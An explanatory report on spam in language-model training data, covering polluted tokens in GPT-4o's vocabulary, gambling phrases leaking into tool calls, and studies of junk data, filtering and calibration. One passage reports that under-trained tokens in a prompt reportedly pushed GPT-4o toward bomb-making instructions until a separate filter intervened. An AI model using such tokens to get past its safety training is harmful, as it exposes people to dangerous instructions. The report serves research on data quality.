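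Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such entries under-trained tokens and describe ways to find them from the vocabulary, the model's weights and its answers to prompts. They found these tokens in many models. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that made ChatGPT produce unrelated and sometimes unsafe answers. Land told MIT Technology Review that developers usually build the tokenizer early but keep filtering the training text for months. Land recommends applying the same filters to the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

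Under-trained tokens can also weaken a model's safety training. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that putting these tokens in a prompt could make GPT-4o start explaining how to build a bomb. A separate safety filter stopped the answer near its end. Geng did not publish the tests.

Zhang and colleagues favour a slightly different explanation, that the spam was present in pretraining but absent from the later stages of training. In their tests, a model that received one polluted token tended to respond with others, as if it had learned them together from pages like the 2019 news page full of lottery phrases. But a model might also confuse these tokens because it never learned to tell them apart.

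Some evidence suggests that part of the spam reached the models. The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* argues that GPT-5 trained on phrases from adult websites, since it could translate some of the polluted tokens into English. GPT-5 failed to translate many others. The post chose which tokens to test by the size of their internal values in OpenAI's open model, and one commenter objected that many factors affect this size.

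### Estimating frequency from a token's rank

Zhang and colleagues also tried to work out how much spam was in GPT-4o's training text. They started from Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so that the 100,000th most common word is about twice as frequent as the 200,000th. They treated a token's position in the vocabulary as its approximate rank and estimated the frequency *F* of the token at position *i* as

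*F*(*i*) = *e*^*a* × *i*^*b*

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to corpora whose token counts are known. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. Real tokens scatter widely around it, so the researchers fitted three lines. One runs through the middle of the points, and the other two serve as lower and upper bounds, with about 1% of tokens below the first and about 0.1% above the second. Byte-pair encoding itself also sets limits, because a string cannot occur more often than any of its parts or less often than a longer string that contains it.

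To check the method, they mixed Chinese web pages into four open corpora and used the bounds from each corpus to predict frequencies in the others. At least 96% of the polluted tokens fell within the predicted bounds for three of the corpora, but only 60% to 69% did for the fourth, Dolma. The bounds are wide, which makes this test easy to pass, and the method's overestimate for mC4 suggests that single estimates from the middle line are rough.

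They then applied the method to the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

1. From its position, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text.
2. They collected pages from Common Crawl that contain the name and measured its share of their text. The paper's figures imply a share of about 0.017%, or one part in 5,900.
3. They divided the first number by the second, which gives 0.5% as the share of such pages in GPT-4o's Chinese training data.

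As a test, researchers added such pages to the Pile, a mostly English corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and three of its fragments were also close to their GPT-4o positions. Other rates gave clearly different results.

The match makes 0.5% plausible, but other combinations of page count and name frequency could produce the same position. If the name were twice as common on the pages OpenAI collected as on the ones the researchers found, half as many pages would give the same result. The test also measures a share of a mostly English mixture, whereas the estimate is a share of Chinese text.

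A more basic problem is that a token's position depends only on the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. If the company cleaned its data before training the model, the true share could be far below 0.5%. The models' trouble with polluted tokens is a reason to suspect this, since a phrase that was common throughout training should be easy to repeat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the estimate without OpenAI's data.

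Their paper also reports that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite word for "hello". That is misleading, because their formula weights each token by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, which accounts for a factor of 2.5, so the estimated number of occurrences is almost the same for both.

### Gambling phrases in tool calls

In 2026 the spam phrases began to appear in the output of OpenAI's models, mostly when a model was supposed to call a tool, such as a program that runs commands or updates a customer's record. To call a tool, the model writes a structured message with the tool's name and inputs, usually in a data format called JSON. Other software intercepts the message and runs the tool, so users do not normally see the message. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its open models, the message belongs to a named channel,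 and marker tokens separate its parts.

The earliest dated failure, from 23 January 2026, is in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*. A telephone assistant built on GPT-5.2 correctly recorded a caller's number and then added the characters 乐盈, which had nothing to do with the call. Later calls produced other fragments, including the name of a card-gambling brand. The assistant ran at temperature 0, where the software picks the token the model rates most probable, so the odd phrases did not come from random sampling. The user never saw the problem with GPT-4.1, which has the same polluted vocabulary, so the vocabulary alone cannot explain the failures.

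Soon afterwards, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had put gambling phrases in its messages and in a code file. Another user in the discussion posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex, while discussing test plans in Japanese, printed a tool call as ordinary text with a lottery phrase in the middle. The call was only a request for the computer's date.

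In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer describes GPT-5.2-Chat printing the names of gambling sites instead of calling a tool. It then repeated the tool's name, running up charges, until the developer restarted the server. In the undated post *今天用发现了广告,多个codex acp反代的模型的思考中存在*, 船长 reports similar text from two Codex models in another company's app, where it made conversations unusable. Another undated post, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, shows lottery phrases from GPT-5.4 in a system meant to update insurance details. These are complaints from people who had the problem, so they don't show how often it happened.

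### What went wrong in these calls

Unrelated users received some of the same strings. The telephone assistant, the chat agent and the insurance system all produced the same Thai phrase, meaning "read the full text", after the same opening bracket. Separate faults or break-ins at three customers are unlikely to explain this, so the source was probably OpenAI's models or servers. The Thai phrase also suggests that the problem involves rare tokens in general, and gambling phrases may stand out only because the vocabulary contains so many of them.

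The logs also suggest that the model produced a nearly correct tool call with wrong tokens in a few places, and that the software then failed to recognise it. In the log from 20 February, the lottery phrase comes directly before the word "json", where OpenAI's published format has a special marker. Just before the phrase is the Armenian word for "commentary", the English name of the channel that normally carries tool calls. Other logs contain half-translated versions of the same word in Telugu and Georgian. A single polluted token can hold a whole slogan, so one wrong choice can produce text that looks like an advertisement.

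Tool calls also failed without any spam. The post *GPT-5.2 occasionally fails to produce valid tool call* describes GPT-5.2 returning a tool's inputs as ordinary text, which the user did not see with GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 in the same setup. Malformed calls are therefore the best-supported explanation of when the phrases appear, and the polluted vocabulary explains why the text is about lotteries. Neither explains why the models started producing malformed calls. One forum user suspected that OpenAI had fine-tuned a model on polluted data. This is possible, but nobody outside the company can check.

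The developer with the chat agent could not reproduce the failure after removing two settings, one that allowed zero tool calls and one that prevented several calls at once. If the software blocks a tool call that the model is about to make, the model might output an unsuitable token instead. But the developer wondered whether the improvement was a coincidence, and nobody seems to have run a controlled test.

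Some users blamed long conversations. The person who posted the February log had seen Chinese text only when the context, the text the model takes into account, was long. The log shows only about 38,000 tokens in use out of a possible 258,400 (15%), though that is still a lot of text, and length might make the error more likely. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, where lottery phrases followed the normal reports of scheduled tasks, a user suggests in one reply that the problem comes from the way the software summarises old context, but calls this "an armchair hypothesis". In another reply, a user claims that Google's Gemini has the same problem, but gives no example.

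Other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Broken character encoding, suggested in a reply to the GPT-5.4 report, normally produces gibberish, not the names of real lottery sites. Some users suspected a hack or secret advertising, but the quoted outputs contain no links, and many are ungrammatical fragments such as "win the lottery every day cannot", which would make poor advertisements. Web search was off in the chat agent's case, so the model had not copied the phrases from a page it had just read.

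### OpenAI's response and later reports

OpenAI's support account replied in the Codex discussion that it could "definitely see the Chinese characters", and asked whether other models produced them too. The company later asked for the IDs of affected requests. According to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, OpenAI otherwise spent months closing new threads and merging them with old ones. It first acknowledged the issue on 25 July and said it expected a future model update to fix it.

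From August, ordinary users also encountered the problem when ChatGPT sometimes added foreign words or scraps of gambling and pornography advertisements to the titles it generates for conversations. 爱范儿 suggests several causes, including polluted tokens, foreign words with a similar meaning to the title, and symbols that the model wrongly processes as control markers. These are informed guesses, since the writers had no access to the system. In October, *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) described gambling text in a ChatGPT notification and noted that the known cases do not establish a common cause or a coordinated attack.

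OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause by early December 2026. It has explained another odd habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins. *Where the goblins came from* traces that habit to a reward used in training, which OpenAI then removed.

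## Training experiments on junk data and what models know

The most direct way to learn what spam does to a model would be to train it twice, with and without spam, and compare the results. Researchers have mostly used stand-ins instead, such as invented biographies, random text and tweets. Two of the best-known results seem to conflict. In one experiment, junk data cut the number of facts a model stored by a factor of 20. In another, models with enough training learned more from raw web text than from any of five filtered versions. Most of the difference comes from how much training the models had and how easily they could distinguish the junk from useful text.

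### Invented biographies with seven-eighths junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented facts so that they could measure a model's knowledge exactly. A program generated fictional people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. It then wrote short biographies in varied sentences, and the researchers trained small models from scratch on these alone.

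Because the facts are random, Allen-Zhu and Li can calculate how many bits of information they contain. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and a whole biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name. The researchers call each occurrence of a fact in training an "exposure". The models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit per parameter after 100. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

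The next experiment added junk data. Only one-eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long as it had without the junk. Even so, the models stored as little as one-twentieth as much about the people in the useful biographies.

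| Training data | Exposures per useful fact | Relative length of training | Loss of capacity | Approximate bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | 8 | 20-fold | 0.05 |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 24 | 3-fold | 0.33 |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 48 | 1.5-fold | 0.67 |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 80 | 1.3-fold | 0.77 |

The table measures every loss relative to the first row, which understates the effect of junk in the later rows. At 1,000 exposures, models store about two bits per parameter without junk and about 0.77 with it, so junk cuts storage by a factor of about 2.6.

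The junk data did its damage by slowing down learning. It can't have filled up the models' capacity, since the models learned almost nothing about the people it described. A likely reason for the slowdown is that most of each training update pushed the parameters toward facts that hardly ever came up again.

The damage should be greatest for fairly rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through Common Crawl might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. Junk is unlikely to stop a model from learning that, but it could interfere with learning the founding date of a small company.

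### Repetitive junk

When the junk instead repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the models stored as much about the people in the useful data as they did without any junk, even though junk still made up seven-eighths of the tokens.

The 1,000 junk biographies contain only about 48,000 bits, which even a small model can learn quickly. After that, more copies barely change its parameters. The biographies of 100 million people contain about 4.8 billion bits, and a model trained on each one once or twice never learns to predict them.

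Web spam includes both types. A casino slogan copied onto thousands of pages resembles the 1,000 biographies. A generated catalogue, in which every page has different model numbers, prices and telephone numbers, is more like the 100 million. Allen-Zhu and Li give a random product's serial number as an example of information that is useless to a model. If their result holds for web data, deduplication mostly removes the less harmful kind of spam, although it also saves computing time.

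### Labelling the source of a text

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a partial remedy. They put the same special token in front of every useful biography, without any explanation of what it meant. With 100 exposures, this cut the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. With 300 exposures, the models stored as much as models trained on 100 exposures without junk. The models apparently learned to prioritize storing text that followed the token. They suggest that developers could get the same effect by putting a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every web page.

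Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the domain name in front of each page for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. A model trained without domain names scored 55.7 with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The method also helped on less strictly filtered corpora and with models of up to eight billion parameters. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the names help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

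Later results are less consistent. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and could not reproduce the benefit of the two-stage method. When they mixed labelled and unlabelled pages throughout training, full web addresses helped, but only if the test prompt included worked examples. With five examples, a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. When the prompt had no examples, the average score after 100 billion tokens was 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without them.

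*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation based on experiments with artificial languages. A model that has relied on labels becomes worse at identifying the type of text from a short passage, but a longer prompt gives it more clues.

The type of label matters too. Fan and colleagues found that quality scores and broad topic and format labels did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that more detailed labels do help. A model trained with detailed topic and format labels overtook an ordinary one trained on 20 billion more tokens.

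None of these studies measured whether the labels reduce harm from spam. The format labels that Fan and colleagues used include "Spam / Ads", but FineWeb-Edu's classifier had already removed most such pages, so the experiment could not show much about spam pages. Labels by domain would be unreliable for some spam. Casino text on a hacked university site would carry the university's name, and spam on an expired domain that a spammer bought would carry that domain's label.

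### Raw Common Crawl against five filters

Developers usually compare filters using a fixed amount of computing, which favours the corpus from which a model learns the most per token. But filtering also reduces the amount of text, and a developer with plenty of computing could run out of text first. Mohri and colleagues therefore looked for the best result a model could reach on each corpus, regardless of how much computing it took.

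They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages from before 2023. They then made five filtered versions of the smallest sample, using the filters that keep between 2.1% and 50.4% of the data. Their models had between 15 million and seven billion parameters, and most trained on the same text many times. The main measure was the average loss on text from three other collections, C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, the last of which was written by a language model. All three are fairly clean, so the test did not favour models trained on raw web pages.

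The smallest model did better with any of the four looser filters than with the raw sample, even after 100 billion tokens of training, and there was no sign that this would change. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the raw sample than with any of the five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with one billion parameters trained on the raw sample.

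Repetition probably explains much of this. RefinedWeb's rules leave about 87 million of the 670 million tokens. In a training run of 11 billion tokens, a model goes through the raw sample about 16 times and the RefinedWeb version about 126 times. By the end of the run, it has little left to learn from the filtered text, while the raw sample still contains pages it has not fully learned.

The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, left only about 14 million tokens, which could have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers expanded its filtered dataset to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. The raw sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

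### Projecting the result to the whole crawl

The computing needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the sample. Mohri and colleagues' one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before raw text outperformed text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. It needed three passes through a sample of two billion tokens and ten through the largest sample. The largest sample was 15 times the size of the smallest, so it took about 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text outperformed filtered text on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

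The researchers extended this pattern to the full 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that raw text would overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs they cite, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

The estimate comes from two calculations. One assumes that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter, and the other assumes that they go through the data four times. The results are about the same, but both calculations rely on the same small experiments. The full collection is 24,000 times as big as the largest sample, so the true figure could be very different. Until developers have far more computing power, the result gives them no reason to stop filtering.

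The result also doesn't show that spam is good for models. The raw sample contains everything the filters removed, including pages in other languages, product listings and honest pages with awkward formatting. All of the gain could come from useful text, with spam slightly reducing it. Testing this would require removing only the spam from the raw sample and training again.

### Random strings and shuffled words

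Mohri and colleagues tested two kinds of artificial junk by adding them to the raw sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the second, they took other pages from Common Crawl and shuffled the words on each page. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text.

The smallest model did worse when its training data included either random strings or shuffled pages. At 330 million parameters, a model trained with random strings came close to one trained without them. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the models trained on mixtures with shuffled pages had overtaken the one trained on the normal sample, except for the model with the most extreme mixture, which was still improving.

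A model can still learn which words are related from a page whose words have been shuffled. A shuffled page about France, for example, still contains both "France" and "Paris". Keyword-stuffed spam is similar. A page that lists "plumber", "boiler", "Leeds" and "emergency" in no sensible order contains some information about plumbing, although less than a normal page would.

The shuffled pages had one measurable drawback, which appeared at the start of a document, where there are no earlier words to show whether the text is in order. On predictions of the first token alone, the model trained with twice as much shuffled text as normal text lost its advantage. The drawback disappeared after a few words, once the model could recognise normal prose.

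Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found a similarly small effect with random tokens. The nonsense phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary partly motivated the study. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a collection of eight billion tokens with added noise. When 5% of the training data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20% it rose by about 1%. Some of the increase occurred because the models spent training steps on noise, and the difference was smaller between models that had trained on the same amount of clean text.

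Ru and colleagues also found that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its other abilities. In one version, they drew the noise from a narrow range of the vocabulary, which made it easier to predict. The resulting model had a lower loss on clean text than one trained with fully random noise. But when they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values, the model with the lower loss gave an average accuracy about 1.4 points lower. The difference vanished with a slightly more complex classifier.

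### Why junk can be harmless to a large model

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process junk in parts of the network that do not interfere with the rest. They show how this could work in a much simpler model, which predicts outputs from inputs through a limited number of channels, *r*. The number of channels, called the rank, represents the model's size. The training data contain *ρ* different patterns, some useful and some junk, and the inputs for different patterns do not overlap, so the model can always tell them apart. The lowest average error it can reach is

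error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

Each σ² measures how much the model's loss falls when it learns one pattern, and the values are ordered from largest to smallest. The model learns the top *r* patterns, and its loss is the sum of the remaining σ² values and the unavoidable noise. If it has at least as many channels as there are patterns, only the noise remains, and the junk doesn't increase the loss.

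Suppose a corpus contains three unrelated patterns of equal strength, with casino text making up 50% of it, recipes 30% and chemistry 20%. A model with two channels learns the casino and recipe patterns but not the chemistry one, because the average error counts every token equally. A model with three channels learns all three, so the casino text no longer does any harm.

The formula describes the best result a model could reach, not how long training takes to reach it. In the biography experiments, each junk person was so rare that an ideal model would have ignored all of them, yet they did great damage at 100 exposures. The damage shrank with more training, as the theory would suggest, but was still substantial at 1,000 exposures.

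The effect of the source label also fits the theory. The useful and junk biographies were written in the same style, so the model could not distinguish them at the start of a biography. The label made them distinguishable, and most of the damage disappeared. Random strings are distinguishable without a label because ordinary pages don't begin with text like "htb hqovl".

Fluent spam, such as a fake product review, can look just like honest text, so a model cannot be expected to tell the two apart.

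### Odd text and false text

Odd text and false text affect a model differently. Shuffled pages are unlike the text people test or use the model on, so training on them doesn't change its predictions on normal text much. False text looks normal but has the wrong continuation. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will get the capital wrong. A larger model would not solve this, because training rewards it for matching the frequencies in the corpus.

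A second model in their paper shows when a filter helps against false text. It assumes that a trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. Suppose a share *p* of the relevant examples gives the right answer, and a filter keeps a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the wrong ones. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*/*a*)

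If 60% of the examples are right, and the filter keeps half of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones, the probability rises from 60% to 75%. But if the right examples are in untidy forum posts and the wrong ones are in polished articles by sellers, a filter based on style might keep 10% of the right examples and 30% of the wrong ones. The probability would then fall to 33%, and the filter would make the model worse on this subject. However much text it removes, a filter helps only if the share of wrong examples it keeps (*b*) is smaller than the share of right ones (*a*).

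To gauge how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl by keyword for documents related to questions from MMLU, a multi-subject exam. They then had the language model GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. The table shows the averages, apparently in documents per question.

| Exam subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
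|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. If these ratios are typical, false text is too rare to make a model's answers on such exams much worse.

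But spammers have little reason to write about astronomy or world religions. These exam subjects barely cover the topics where commercial spam is densest, such as gambling, loans, weight-loss products and "best" lists. The ratio could be much worse for those topics, since sellers may have written most of the pages. The count also covers only pages from before 2023, when few were machine-written. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether the growth of AI-generated text will be harmful.

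### Looser filters for larger models

Other experiments support the idea that the best filter depends on computing power. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which scores web pages by their similarity to questions from standard tests. The researchers trained more than 500 models and compared the results of keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the text.

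On Nemotron-CC, a lightly filtered web corpus that also includes machine-rephrased text, keeping 3% worked best with 10²⁰ operations. At 10²³ operations, the projected best was 30%. The researchers fitted the best percentage to keep, *F*, as a function of the number of operations, *C*:

*F* = 0.00004 × *C*^0.25

Ten times as much computing therefore raises the best percentage of text to keep by a factor of about 1.8. For text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules, the exponent was only 0.14, so the same increase raises that percentage by a factor of about 1.4. At 10²³ operations, keeping about 10% of that text was still best.

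The first formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and the second at about 10³⁰, but these figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments and are very uncertain. Rounding in the exponent of 0.14 alone could change the second figure by a factor of ten in either direction. Keeping 100% would also mean skipping only the last filter, because both corpora had already passed earlier filters that remove much of the crude spam.

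The best filter became looser mainly because the models got bigger. When the researchers fixed the size at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained for longer, the best percentage of text to keep rose much more slowly. This fits the idea that a model needs spare capacity to benefit from lower-quality text.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that models trained for ten passes on the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline corpus did better than models trained for one pass on a RefinedWeb corpus ten times as large. This was true at every computing budget they tried, which seems to favour strict filtering.

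The effect of repeating strictly filtered text depended on a setting called weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorisation. In the largest test, a model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 after ten passes with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. It scored 0.550 with the usual setting when it had enough strictly filtered text to avoid repetition, so repetition lowered the score even with the higher weight decay.

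These findings conflict less with those of Mohri and colleagues than they appear to, because Fang and colleagues let the model go through the looser corpus only once, while Mohri and colleagues also repeated the raw text. Fang and colleagues expect the looser corpus to produce the better model if text is much scarcer than computing power and the model can go through the corpus a few times.

### Further training on viral tweets

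In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished chat models on posts from Twitter, now called X, and then repeated the instruction tuning. Each training set contained only about 1.2 million tokens, far less than the billions or trillions used to train a model from scratch.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. For the second definition, the language model GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. One of its six criteria for junk was "spam-like repetitive phrases or promotional content". The others included conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasting about an expensive lifestyle.

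The table shows how accurately one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answered difficult school science questions when prompted to reason step by step. Without training on tweets, it scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk in the tweets | Junk defined by engagement | Junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

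Training on pure junk of either kind lowered accuracy. But when junk was defined by content, the definition closer to spam, accuracy on this test did not fall as long as at least 20% of the tweets were good. Web corpora are always mixtures, so the results for mixtures are more relevant to pretraining than those for pure junk.

Most of the model's mistakes came from skipping steps or answering without any reasoning, so the tweets may have taught it to be brief more than they damaged its knowledge. However, the damage was hard to reverse. Even with ten times as many instruction examples as before, the model trained on engagement junk still scored about 17 points below the original on this test.

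These experiments would be most relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with unfiltered text from social media. They are less relevant to spam scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens, which the model processes long before instruction tuning.

### Reconciling the results

Four factors account for most of the apparent disagreement.

- **Model size.** In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, junk consistently hurt the model with 15 million parameters, while models with 330 million or more could benefit from raw text. Commercial models are far larger, but their corpora are larger too.
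- **Computing.** Junk takes up training steps. It is costly when a developer can only afford one pass through part of the available text, as is usual today, and cheaper when training can continue until the model stops improving.
- **Repetition.** Repeating useful facts makes up for some of the damage, as the improvement between 100 and 1,000 exposures shows. Repetition within the junk makes it easier to learn and so less harmful.
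- **Type of junk.** Random strings are easy to recognise and do little harm. A flood of unique facts in the same style as useful text does much more, and false claims in normal prose could be worse still.

The studies also measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted how many random facts a model stored, while Mohri and colleagues mainly measured average loss on general text. Rare facts make up a small part of ordinary text, so a model could predict that text better on average while learning fewer of those facts.

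The amount of junk also matters. Junk made up 87.5% of the tokens in the biography experiments, whereas a classifier labelled 2.2% of a filtered English corpus as spam or advertising. At 2.2%, junk would add little training time, and Ru and colleagues' results suggest that random noise would barely affect average loss. None of these studies tested training data containing 2% fluent, varied commercial text.

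None of these experiments isolated real commercial spam either. Mohri and colleagues' raw samples certainly contain some, but it is mixed with everything else that filters remove, and Xing and colleagues' content-based junk includes promotional tweets along with other kinds. Perhaps the closest test used FineWeb's 2013 snapshot, where the text with more advertisements and keyword lists produced the worse model. But that text also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from spam.

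A more direct test is now possible because Essential-Web's public labels identify documents that are mainly spam or advertising. Researchers could train one model on a sample that includes these documents and another on a sample that replaces them with ordinary pages. They could then compare how accurately the two models answer questions about loans, casinos and household appliances, as well as astronomy.

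## What theory and indirect evidence say about spam and calibration

Spam could also affect a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. In theory, a false claim that spammers repeat often enough should make a model confidently wrong, unless the model learns to recognise spam. Experiments support both parts of this argument, but they used invented facts and arithmetic instead of real commercial spam.

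### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a calibrated weather forecaster: it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

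ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05. But this model is right 70% of the time overall, so it could get an ECE of zero by reporting 70% confidence in every answer. Its confidence would then be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

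Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the Brier score does not have this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model in the table scores 0.205, slightly better than the 0.21 it would get by always reporting 70% confidence.

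A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to the words of an answer, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or the amount of hedging in its reply. These don't always agree. The argument about spam mainly concerns the probabilities, because pretraining adjusts them directly.

### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A model that is 70% confident in its answers but right only 60% of the time could therefore lower its loss by being less confident. This is an easy adjustment, so training should produce it.

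Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, by their definition, exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds most of these adjustments, and their experiments support the assumption. They asked each model every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models (pretrained but not post-trained), including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

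These models almost certainly trained on some spam, so ordinary amounts of it do not seem to ruin calibration in general. But the questions covered trivia, other facts and mathematics, which attract much less spam than loans or weight-loss pills.

The theory also predicts calibration only on text like the training text. If the corpus is wrong about something, a model can match it perfectly and still be wrong. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a "fact" is anything the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, a model that repeats a spammer's false claim is not hallucinating.

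### A worked example with 40 spam pages

Suppose 100 legitimate pages state a fact and 40 spam pages contradict it with the same false claim. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of page apart minimises its loss by giving the false claim a probability of 40/140, or 29%. If spammers publish ten times as many copies, the probability rises to 400/500, or 80%.

Now suppose the model can recognise nine-tenths of the spam pages by their style or source. When a question looks like ordinary text, only the 40 unrecognised copies count against the honest pages, and the probability of the false claim falls back to 29%. If the model recognises all the spam, the probability falls close to zero. The false claim would still be likely after a prompt that reads like spam, because the model learned the claim from similar text.

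The last column of the table shows the calibration error on a test made up entirely of questions like this one.

| Spam pages | Share the model recognises | Probability of false claim | Most likely answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 29% | True | 0.29 |
| 400 | None | 80% | False | 0.80 |
| 400 | 90% | 29% | True | 0.29 |
| 400 | All | Near 0 | True | Near 0 |

The model is underconfident in the first row, where its most likely answer is always right but gets a probability of only 71%, and badly overconfident in the second. In every row, it is calibrated to the corpus, because its probabilities match how often the claims appear in the kind of text it is predicting.

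A general test could easily miss the problem, because if 1% of the questions were like those in the second row, they would add at most 0.008 to the ECE.

The second row assumes that the spammers reword the claim enough to escape deduplication. The example also assumes that the model is large enough and trains long enough to learn the frequencies accurately.

### Evidence that repetition matters

The closest test of the frequency argument is Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one version, all the incorrect solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule. When these were as common as correct solutions, models with 418 million to three billion parameters did not favor the correct ones, assigning them between 49% and 51% of the probability.

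When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability on 72% of the problems. When 80% followed it, that share rose to 90%.

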